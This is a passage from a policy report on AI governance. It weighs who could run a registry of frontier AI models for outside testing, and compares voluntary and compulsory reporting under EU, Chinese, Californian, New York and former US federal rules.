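Camelli and de Mooij, who work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed a more ambitious plan for the Dialogue six months before it met. They wanted governments to negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes, the first of which would be a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework. The scientific panel and national regulators would write the framework together. It would contain:

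- a common approach to testing and evaluation;
- shared categories of risk;
- thresholds above which developers disclose information;
- minimum requirements for transparency.

The plan's disclosure thresholds could serve as a registry's entry rule, and its transparency requirements could determine what each entry contains. A separate annex on national rules would set minimum documentation requirements and offer templates for countries to recognise one another's procedures, so developers might not have to file the same facts several times. The plan doesn't specify who would hold the information, how outside testers would get access to a model or what would happen to the findings.

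Those who want the UN to lead argue that only the UN includes everyone. By their count, 118 countries have no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance, and they expect arrangements among a few powerful states and companies to serve their members' interests. They accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards.

The timetable is the plan's biggest weakness. It allows 6 months to agree on the scope, 12 to explore the substance and 6 to negotiate a text for the General Assembly. If the compute behind the largest models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow sixteenfold in those two years, and any fixed threshold written at the start will be out of date. The plan also depends on the scientific panel to recommend benchmarks and define how to test models. The panel avoids policy recommendations, so it may not want to choose thresholds with legal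 or commercial consequences. Finally, the plan requires turning a forum that can't negotiate into one that can, despite American objections.

### Who could keep the list

No existing organisation combines a membership that includes both the United States and China with experience of testing frontier models.

| Possible registrar | Members | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UN body | All UN member states | Can claim to act for every country | American opposition; years of negotiation |
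| ITU | Nearly every country | Already runs a worldwide technical register | Little experience of red-team testing |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich democracies | Already publishes reports from AI developers | China isn't a member |
| International network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union | Has specialists who test frontier models | China isn't a member; each institute answers to its own government |
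| Private non-profit | Anyone who agrees to its rules | Could open within months | Needs money; its host country can give it orders |

ITU is a better candidate than its focus on telecommunications suggests, because it already keeps the Master International Frequency Register, in which governments record the radio frequencies their stations and satellites use. Rival states take part because properly recording a frequency gives them a claim to protection from interference. An AI registry offers no comparable benefit. ITU held a workshop on testing AI in July 2026, and its 2025 dialogue recorded the call for registries, but setting benchmarks is very different from deciding who may use a model without safeguards. The American government might also treat ITU as just another UN body.

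The government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) could vet testers and read sensitive reports better than anyone else on the list. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July. But membership didn't protect the AI Security Institute in September, when another member's government asked developers to withhold their models from it.

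Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could act as a neutral broker on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Several other institutes already use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Britain's prime minister also wants to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global agreement. AISI has the skills to run a registry, but its own access depends on American goodwill, so it would struggle to hold American developers to the rules. China would probably not see it as neutral either.

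A private non-profit could avoid some of this disagreement by keeping its work small and routine. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the world's domain names, is a precedent. Other governments complained for years about its contract with the US Department of Commerce, which ended only in 2016, but companies and governments everywhere used the system anyway. An AI registrar would face the same complaint about its host country, so it would be best to base it in a country without frontier developers.

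A global registry would also need to be independent of the companies it listed. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about outside evaluators who work within AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish, to have no frontier developer as an owner or governor, to do no other significant business with these companies, and to take no payment that depends on their findings. A registrar could follow the same rules, which would allow it to charge every listed developer a flat fee but not to sell them consulting.

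The United States may soon have a private AI regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could converge on one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. If such a body kept records of American models, it might be better for a global registrar to copy the public entries than to ask developers for the same information again.

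Governments would need to trust a registrar less if it held less information. A non-profit could publish the public entries and pass testers' applications to the national institutes, which would vet applicants from their own countries. Full test reports and unreleased plans would stay with the developer and whichever institute it chose, so the United States wouldn't have to send secrets to the UN, nor China to the OECD.

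### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The closest thing to a voluntary international registry is a set of questionnaires that the OECD publishes. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework where any of these organisations can describe how it follows the code.

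The original questionnaire covered seven areas: risk identification and evaluation, risk management and security, transparency about advanced systems, internal governance and incidents, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Several questions concern red-teaming, including how the organisation tests its systems, whether it uses independent experts and how outsiders can report a fault. Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them.

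Thirteen companies had promised to take part when the framework opened, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations. So most of the leading American developers were willing to answer an international body's questions voluntarily. But many of the other participants weren't frontier developers, and no Chinese developer took part in the first round.

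The framework's main weakness for testers is that it describes organisations rather than particular models. Google, for example, can explain how it red-teams its models in general without giving a model's version, test dates or access levels, or naming the person who can approve a test. A tester who read all 20 reports would learn a lot about company policy but not which model to request in January.

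The G7's digital ministers updated the Hiroshima Process framework in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts said that the framework now draws on additional sources of data, and that work was under way to encourage use of the OECD's standard categories of AI incidents. The texts that G7 leaders issued at their summit in Évian a month later didn't mention the Hiroshima Process. A government that wanted to try a registry cheaply could ask the OECD to add an optional page for each model, with a contact, the next test dates and a list of completed outside tests. Developers already have accounts there and know the forms. This would be a good pilot for American, European and Japanese models, though Chinese developers would have little reason to join a scheme designed by the G7.

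### Thirty years of the UN arms register

Governments have run a voluntary global register of weapons, which are much more sensitive than software. The UN General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after the Gulf War drew attention to how many weapons Iraq had been able to buy. Each year the UN asks every member state to report its imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. States that don't report face no penalty.

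About 95 governments reported on their trade in 1992. Participation peaked at 126 for 2001, or two-thirds of the UN's members at the time. It fell to around 80 for 2008 and around 50 for 2012, about a quarter of the members. It has fluctuated since without getting close to the peak.

These figures make the register look worse than it was. When participation was high, many of the reports were "nil" reports from countries that had bought and sold nothing, and some of the decline came from such countries no longer filing. Most of the biggest exporters kept reporting, so the register still covered much of the trade. The number of member countries would also be a poor measure of an AI registry's success, because a hundred governments without a frontier developer would add less coverage than one American company.

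The register was also designed so that outsiders can check it. If Germany reports selling 20 tanks to Chile and Chile reports buying 12, readers know that something is wrong. If Chile reports nothing, they still know about the sale. An AI registry could copy this by asking developers and testers to file separate notices of each test. Readers could then question a developer's claim of an outside test if no tester had reported one.

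The most worrying episode in the register's history began in the late 1990s, when China stopped reporting because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which China regards as part of its own territory. China returned only in 2007, after the United States had stopped listing those sales, so the register lacked reports from one of the world's main arms traders for about a decade.

An AI registry could run into the same problem over diplomatic recognition as soon as it opens, because each entry gives the developer's address. If a company in Taipei listed a model, the registrar would have to decide which country to name, if any. It could list only the city, and should settle this before the registry opens. A global registrar needs to keep its entries free of anything that a government could read as recognition of a state or a border.

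Even so, states would have to share more with a testing registry than they did with the arms register. They reported only past sales, and the body that received the reports never handled the weapons. The closest equivalent for AI would be a yearly list of released models and completed tests. Governments could probably agree on such a list sooner than on anything involving unreleased models.

### A few willing states or all of them

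The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign the September 2026 call for mandatory testing and a possible international body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. So the governments most willing to create a registry have very few frontier models to list in it.

The signatories do have buying power, though. They include Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia, whose governments could favour listed models when they buy AI. The United States wouldn't need to join, as long as its government didn't forbid listing. The September dispute shows that it might, at least for unreleased models. A coalition without the United States should therefore start with released models, where Washington has less of a lead to protect.

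A universal registry is attractive because the most dangerous model could come from any country. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China if it is to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI. That is probably right for guardrails, since a limit that binds only one side gives the other an advantage. Having both countries matters less for a registry used for testing, because a fault that outsiders find in an American model is worth repairing whether or not anyone has tested the Chinese ones.

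Suppose, for illustration, that there are 15 frontier models: nine American, five Chinese and one European. A coalition that included the United States and Europe but not China could list ten of them. If it had a 50% chance of being set up, the expected number of listed models would be five. A universal registry could list all 15, so it would need at least a one-in-three chance of being set up to match that. Given what the American and Chinese governments have said, one in three looks far too high. If the United States stayed out of the coalition and kept its developers out too, the coalition could list only one model. Its success therefore depends much more on American consent than on how many other countries join.

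If a coalition starts the registry, China may treat it as the wealthy nations' club it has complained about and build another registry around its own organisation in Shanghai. Two registries would be less convenient than one, but they could be manageable if both used the same form, because testers could search them together and developers could file the same entry in both. Agreeing on a form would be much easier than agreeing on who should run a registry. The coalition could also accept entries from developers in countries that hadn't joined.

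The United States and China would find it easiest to cooperate on open-weight models. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving these models. Once anyone can download a model, no government has early access to protect, and a serious fault in it threatens both countries. A shared list of released open-weight models, with a contact for each and a record of repaired faults, would lack most of what makes a registry useful before release, but neither government would have to reveal anything it now treats as secret.

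## Whether registration should be compulsory instead

Several governments already legally require AI developers to report their models, without waiting for an international agreement. The main argument for compulsion is that the least safe developers are the most likely to stay out of a voluntary registry, so it would tend to miss the models that most need testing. A legal duty covers careless companies as well as careful ones, so a developer that complies needn't worry about losing customers to a rival that skipped the work.

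Opponents reply that law is too slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and couldn't enforce the rules on frontier models until August 2026. Developers can also keep a model out of a country whose laws they dislike. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-reading version of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

Companies may also do only the minimum that a law requires. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, find that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and adding detail over time. These drawbacks of specific rules are a better argument against detailed testing rules than against compulsory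 registration, because a duty to give a model's name and a contact won't go out of date when testing methods change.

### The European duty to notify

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the test for "systemic risk", and must include evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. A law firm's copy of the Act, Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, lists the criteria for designation, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can therefore designate a dangerous model that took little compute to train, if someone notices it.

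Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public yet, although the duty to notify has applied since August 2025. Even a bare list of names would help a voluntary registry, because anyone could use it to see which models sold in Europe were missing from the registry.

The Act requires developers of these models to carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Developers can do the testing themselves. But the EU's code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.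 The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days. A registry with a list of vetted testers would make it much harder for developers to claim that nobody suitable was available.

The code also covers testing after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, publish the criteria for choosing them, and not retaliate against those who follow the rules. Signatories have therefore already accepted much of what a testing registry would require, though testers still have to apply to each company separately.

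Enforcement has been gentle so far. The European Commission can now demand documents and access to a model, order changes, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). But its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. By late November it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An earlier issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.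 Four months is too short to tell whether the critics are right.

The Commission is also still working out how outside testing should be done. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. It asks who should qualify, what they should be able to see, and how long a company may delay their reports. A voluntary registry's standard contract would have to cover the same points. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still partly define what counts as "frontier" and as safe. Giving a regulator the power to demand access would still leave open how much testing is enough.

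### China's filing system

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a safety assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements cover most public chatbots.

China's technical standard is unusually specific. According to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), it requires a developer to have a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking what the model generates. The developer also needs at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In sample tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

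Developers submit their self-assessment, keyword list and test questions to the regulator. Officials also test the models with their own questions before approving them, the Financial Times reported in 2024. The public sees little more than the name of the service, the company and the filing number.

The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. No voluntary scheme for AI has come close to those numbers, but they are a poor measure of how well the register covers frontier models, because the duty to file depends on who can use a service rather than on its capabilities. The few most capable models are mixed in with hundreds of modest ones, and a company doesn't have to file a powerful model that it uses only in-house or offers only abroad.

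The tests are also better suited to censorship than to red-teaming, since they mostly concern political content, discrimination, and commercial and personal rights. The 2024 standard mentions biological weapons and malicious software as longer-term risks to watch. A 95% refusal rate is also a weak requirement, since 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one forbidden answer.

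Opponents of compulsory registration can fairly cite China as an example of minimal compliance, since a developer can train its model to pass a fixed test. But China also shows that a government can run a large register without halting its AI industry.

### American rules, federal and state

The United States briefly had a national reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Department of Commerce to collect information from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Developers had to report their training activities, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their red-team tests.

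Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues observed that these requirements applied only to systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The department had proposed but not finalized a rule requiring quarterly reports, so it's hard to say whether compulsory reporting would have worked. The episode mainly shows that a president can revoke a duty created by a predecessor's order more easily than a statute can be undone.

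California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Any developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases a new one, including the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any.

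SB 53 also covers some activity before release. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models in-house. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble the Californian law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. They will also have to file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners with a new office in the state's financial regulator. This is closer to a register than anything in California, although it lists companies rather than models.

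| Rule | Trigger | Information required | Who sees it | Outside testing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model among the most advanced; presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notice with evidence; serious incidents; risk documents on request | Commission; the public should get a list of models | Commission can demand access; the code of practice calls for outside evaluators | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market |
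| China's 2023 measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Self-assessment, keywords, test questions | Regulator; the public sees basic details | By officials, before launch | Warning, order to correct, suspension |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each model, incidents, in-house risks | Public; state emergency office for incidents and in-house risks | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
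| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Much as in California, plus ownership | Public; new state office | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| US order, 2023–25 | Above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biology | Training, security of weights, red-team results | Department of Commerce | None required | Fine or prison for wilful refusal, under the 1950 law behind the order |

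None of these laws gives independent testers a right to examine a model. The EU and China let officials examine models, and the others rely on what developers report. Compulsory registration would therefore prevent models from being missing from the registry much more reliably than it would give testers access to them.

The fines differ more than they seem to. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so the Californian fine matters mainly as bad publicity. The European maximum of 3% equals about 11 days' revenue for any company large enough that 3% exceeds the €15 million minimum. That's enough to make a developer fill in a form, but it might not be enough to make it delay an important release by a month. The power to take a model off the market probably matters more for that.

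All four laws and the American order apply based on a model's properties or its audience, though the two state laws also consider company revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for basing coverage on the company instead, for example on its yearly spending on AI research or computing. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also worry that states will count compute differently, so that the same model is covered in one state and exempt in another.

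Company spending is a better trigger than revenue, because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything. A registration law could use spending to identify the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider to be at the frontier, then require each to list its most capable models, including those it uses only in-house. A small team that cheaply distilled a dangerous model would fall below the spending threshold, so the government would still need a power like the Commission's to add individual models.

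### Microsoft's call for compulsory testing

AsiaOne's *Microsoft urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to require safety testing of the most advanced models, saying that voluntary disclosure wasn't enough. Microsoft had signed the voluntary Paris Declaration only a month earlier.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that developers test their own models, qualified third parties check them independently, and governments test for the most serious risks. Government testing before release would be compulsory for models at the "true frontier". Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* that officials could halt a release they considered too dangerous, and that Smith wants Congress to pass the law in the first half of 2027.

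Microsoft's plan for compulsory testing is in effect licensing, which developers fear a registry will lead to. It also leaves a large gap because it would exempt open-weight models, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. A voluntary registry could partly fill this gap by inviting the developers of those models to offer them for testing before publishing the weights.

Microsoft also has commercial reasons for its position. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, suspects it of trying to keep newer competitors from catching up. The limits on who would face testing make that less likely. But Microsoft's own models don't usually rank among the very best, so the heaviest duty might fall mostly on other companies. The plan would also burden Microsoft, since Giella (2026) notes in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to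 police themselves* that it would require cloud providers, such as Microsoft, to know which customers are using AI models.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership in which developers would share knowledge and access with the federal government in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. It argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China catch up.

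Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued more broadly in 2023 for voluntary standards and outside audits because they are quicker to revise than legislation. In his view, if a company breaks a promise or hurts someone, consumer protection law and the courts can deal with it afterwards.

Both arguments have become weaker. OpenAI made its proposal before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Lawsuits afterwards are a poor remedy for a biological attack, because the damage could far exceed what any company can pay. Thierer's point about speed still holds for test methods, but it is a much weaker objection to a duty to tell someone that a model exists.

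### Hiring a licensed red team

Hadfield and Clark propose a compromise, first published in 2019, that they call a *regulatory market*. A government would decide what results it wants, and licensed private companies would compete to find ways of achieving them. Developers would have to hire one of these companies. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.

They use red-teaming for biological weapons as an example. It would work like this:

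1. The government announces when it will start licensing red-teaming companies, and the date by which every frontier developer must have hired one.
2. A group of experts sets a general standard. A licensed company's work should give high confidence that people outside governments can't use a tested model to get much better at making dangerous toxins, even with the latest methods of attack.
3. Companies apply, and the experts judge their methods and staff.
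4. Each developer signs a contract with a licensed company and pays for its services. It can switch to another if it finds one that is cheaper or faster.
5. The experts keep checking the companies' work, make the standard more precise as they learn, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that fall short.

The developer has to accept outside testing but can choose its tester. The government needs enough expertise to judge red-teamers, though it doesn't have to test every model. Red-teaming companies could also hold licences in several countries, so one test might satisfy several governments without a treaty. Unlike registration alone, this arrangement would provide developers with outside testing and testers with a steady income.

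Testers might go easy on the companies that pay them. Hadfield and Clark answer that the licence sets a minimum quality, so testers compete only on cost and convenience. This is more convincing for the self-driving cars they also discuss, because a government can count accidents and trace them to a lax regulator. Biological attacks should be so rare that a government can learn almost nothing about a red team's quality from the absence of one.

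Governments could instead check testers by planting faults for them to find. Suppose officials hide 20 known faults in a practice model and require a company to find at least 16. A good team with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass about 96% of the time, while a poor team with a 60% chance would pass about 5% of the time. The faults would have to resemble real ones, and officials would need new ones for every round, but this is a much better way to judge testers than waiting for a disaster.

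The small number of customers is harder to deal with. If eight developers shared four licensed red teams equally, each team would have two customers and could lose half its income by upsetting one of them. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each company's share of the market, which preserves competition but doesn't make testers less dependent on their few customers. A registry could help by recording which team tested each model and when a developer changed teams. A developer that switched soon after a bad result would then be expected to explain why.

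### Letting a registry entry satisfy the law

A government could keep registration voluntary but accept an entry as proof that a developer has met some of its legal duties. In August 2025, OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement for California, in which the state would treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 includes a narrower version, which lets the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Microsoft wants governments to recognise one another's assessments when the requirements and methods are equivalent.

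The EU's code of practice is the best evidence that a voluntary scheme can work when the law behind it applies whether or not a developer signs. The Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed. Meta refused in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. It still has to meet the AI Act's requirements and show how it does so, whereas a developer that refused to join a purely voluntary registry would have no such duty.

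If governments accepted one registry entry in place of their separate filings, developers would have the outside incentive that a voluntary registry lacks. For example, if five governments each required a similar 40-hour filing, a single 60-hour entry would save a developer 140 hours. That saving is still small compared with the burden of letting outsiders test an unreleased model, so governments would have to offer more than reduced paperwork to get developers to accept testing.

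A registrar may relax its standards to attract members, and governments may then treat weak entries as good ones. An entry should therefore satisfy only the duties it provides evidence for. A complete public entry could replace a notification form, and a finished outside test could satisfy a duty to get one, until the developer releases a significantly different version. Governments should keep the power to demand more information or run their own tests, and should be able to stop accepting entries if they lose confidence in the registrar.

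### Starting voluntarily, with a deadline

Registration could also start out voluntary and become compulsory later. This would give the registrar time to learn which questions are useless and how long testing takes before the requirements become law.

Lawmakers could make the change conditional, for example by requiring registration only if fewer than 12 of 15 developers had joined after three years. This sounds like a strong threat, but each developer would know that its own decision might not matter. If each of the other 14 has an independent 80% chance of joining, the probability that exactly 11 of them join, which is the only case where the last developer's choice decides the result, is

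364 × 0.8^11 × 0.2^3 ≈ 0.25

In the earlier two-developer example, joining left a developer worse off by 1 whatever the other did. With the same loss here, a developer would join because of the threat only if compulsion would leave it worse off by more than 4. And if the threat worked, the law would never apply to the three developers that stayed out, which might be the ones that most need testing.

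A fixed date avoids both problems. If registration becomes compulsory by law on 1 January 2030 whatever happens, nobody gains by relying on others to join. Some developers would wait until the last day, but those that joined early could influence the registration forms and get used to outside testing before the deadline. The legislature could still repeal the law before then, as Trump revoked Biden's order, but it would have to do so openly.

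It would be better to make the duties compulsory in stages than all at once. The law could start with information that is easy to provide, requiring every frontier developer to give the model's name, a contact, and either a list of outside tests or a statement that there had been none. Access for testers would stay voluntary until the registrar and the testers had shown that they could protect unreleased models. The EU already requires much of the first stage, and California requires a version of it for models at release.

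Compulsory listing would also make voluntary testing work better. Customers would know whether a developer had a frontier model, so the developer would find it much harder to excuse a blank under "external testing". Each country could pass its own law and publish its own list, though the lists would all have to cover the same few facts to be useful across borders. A global registry could then combine the lists while each government kept control of its own files.
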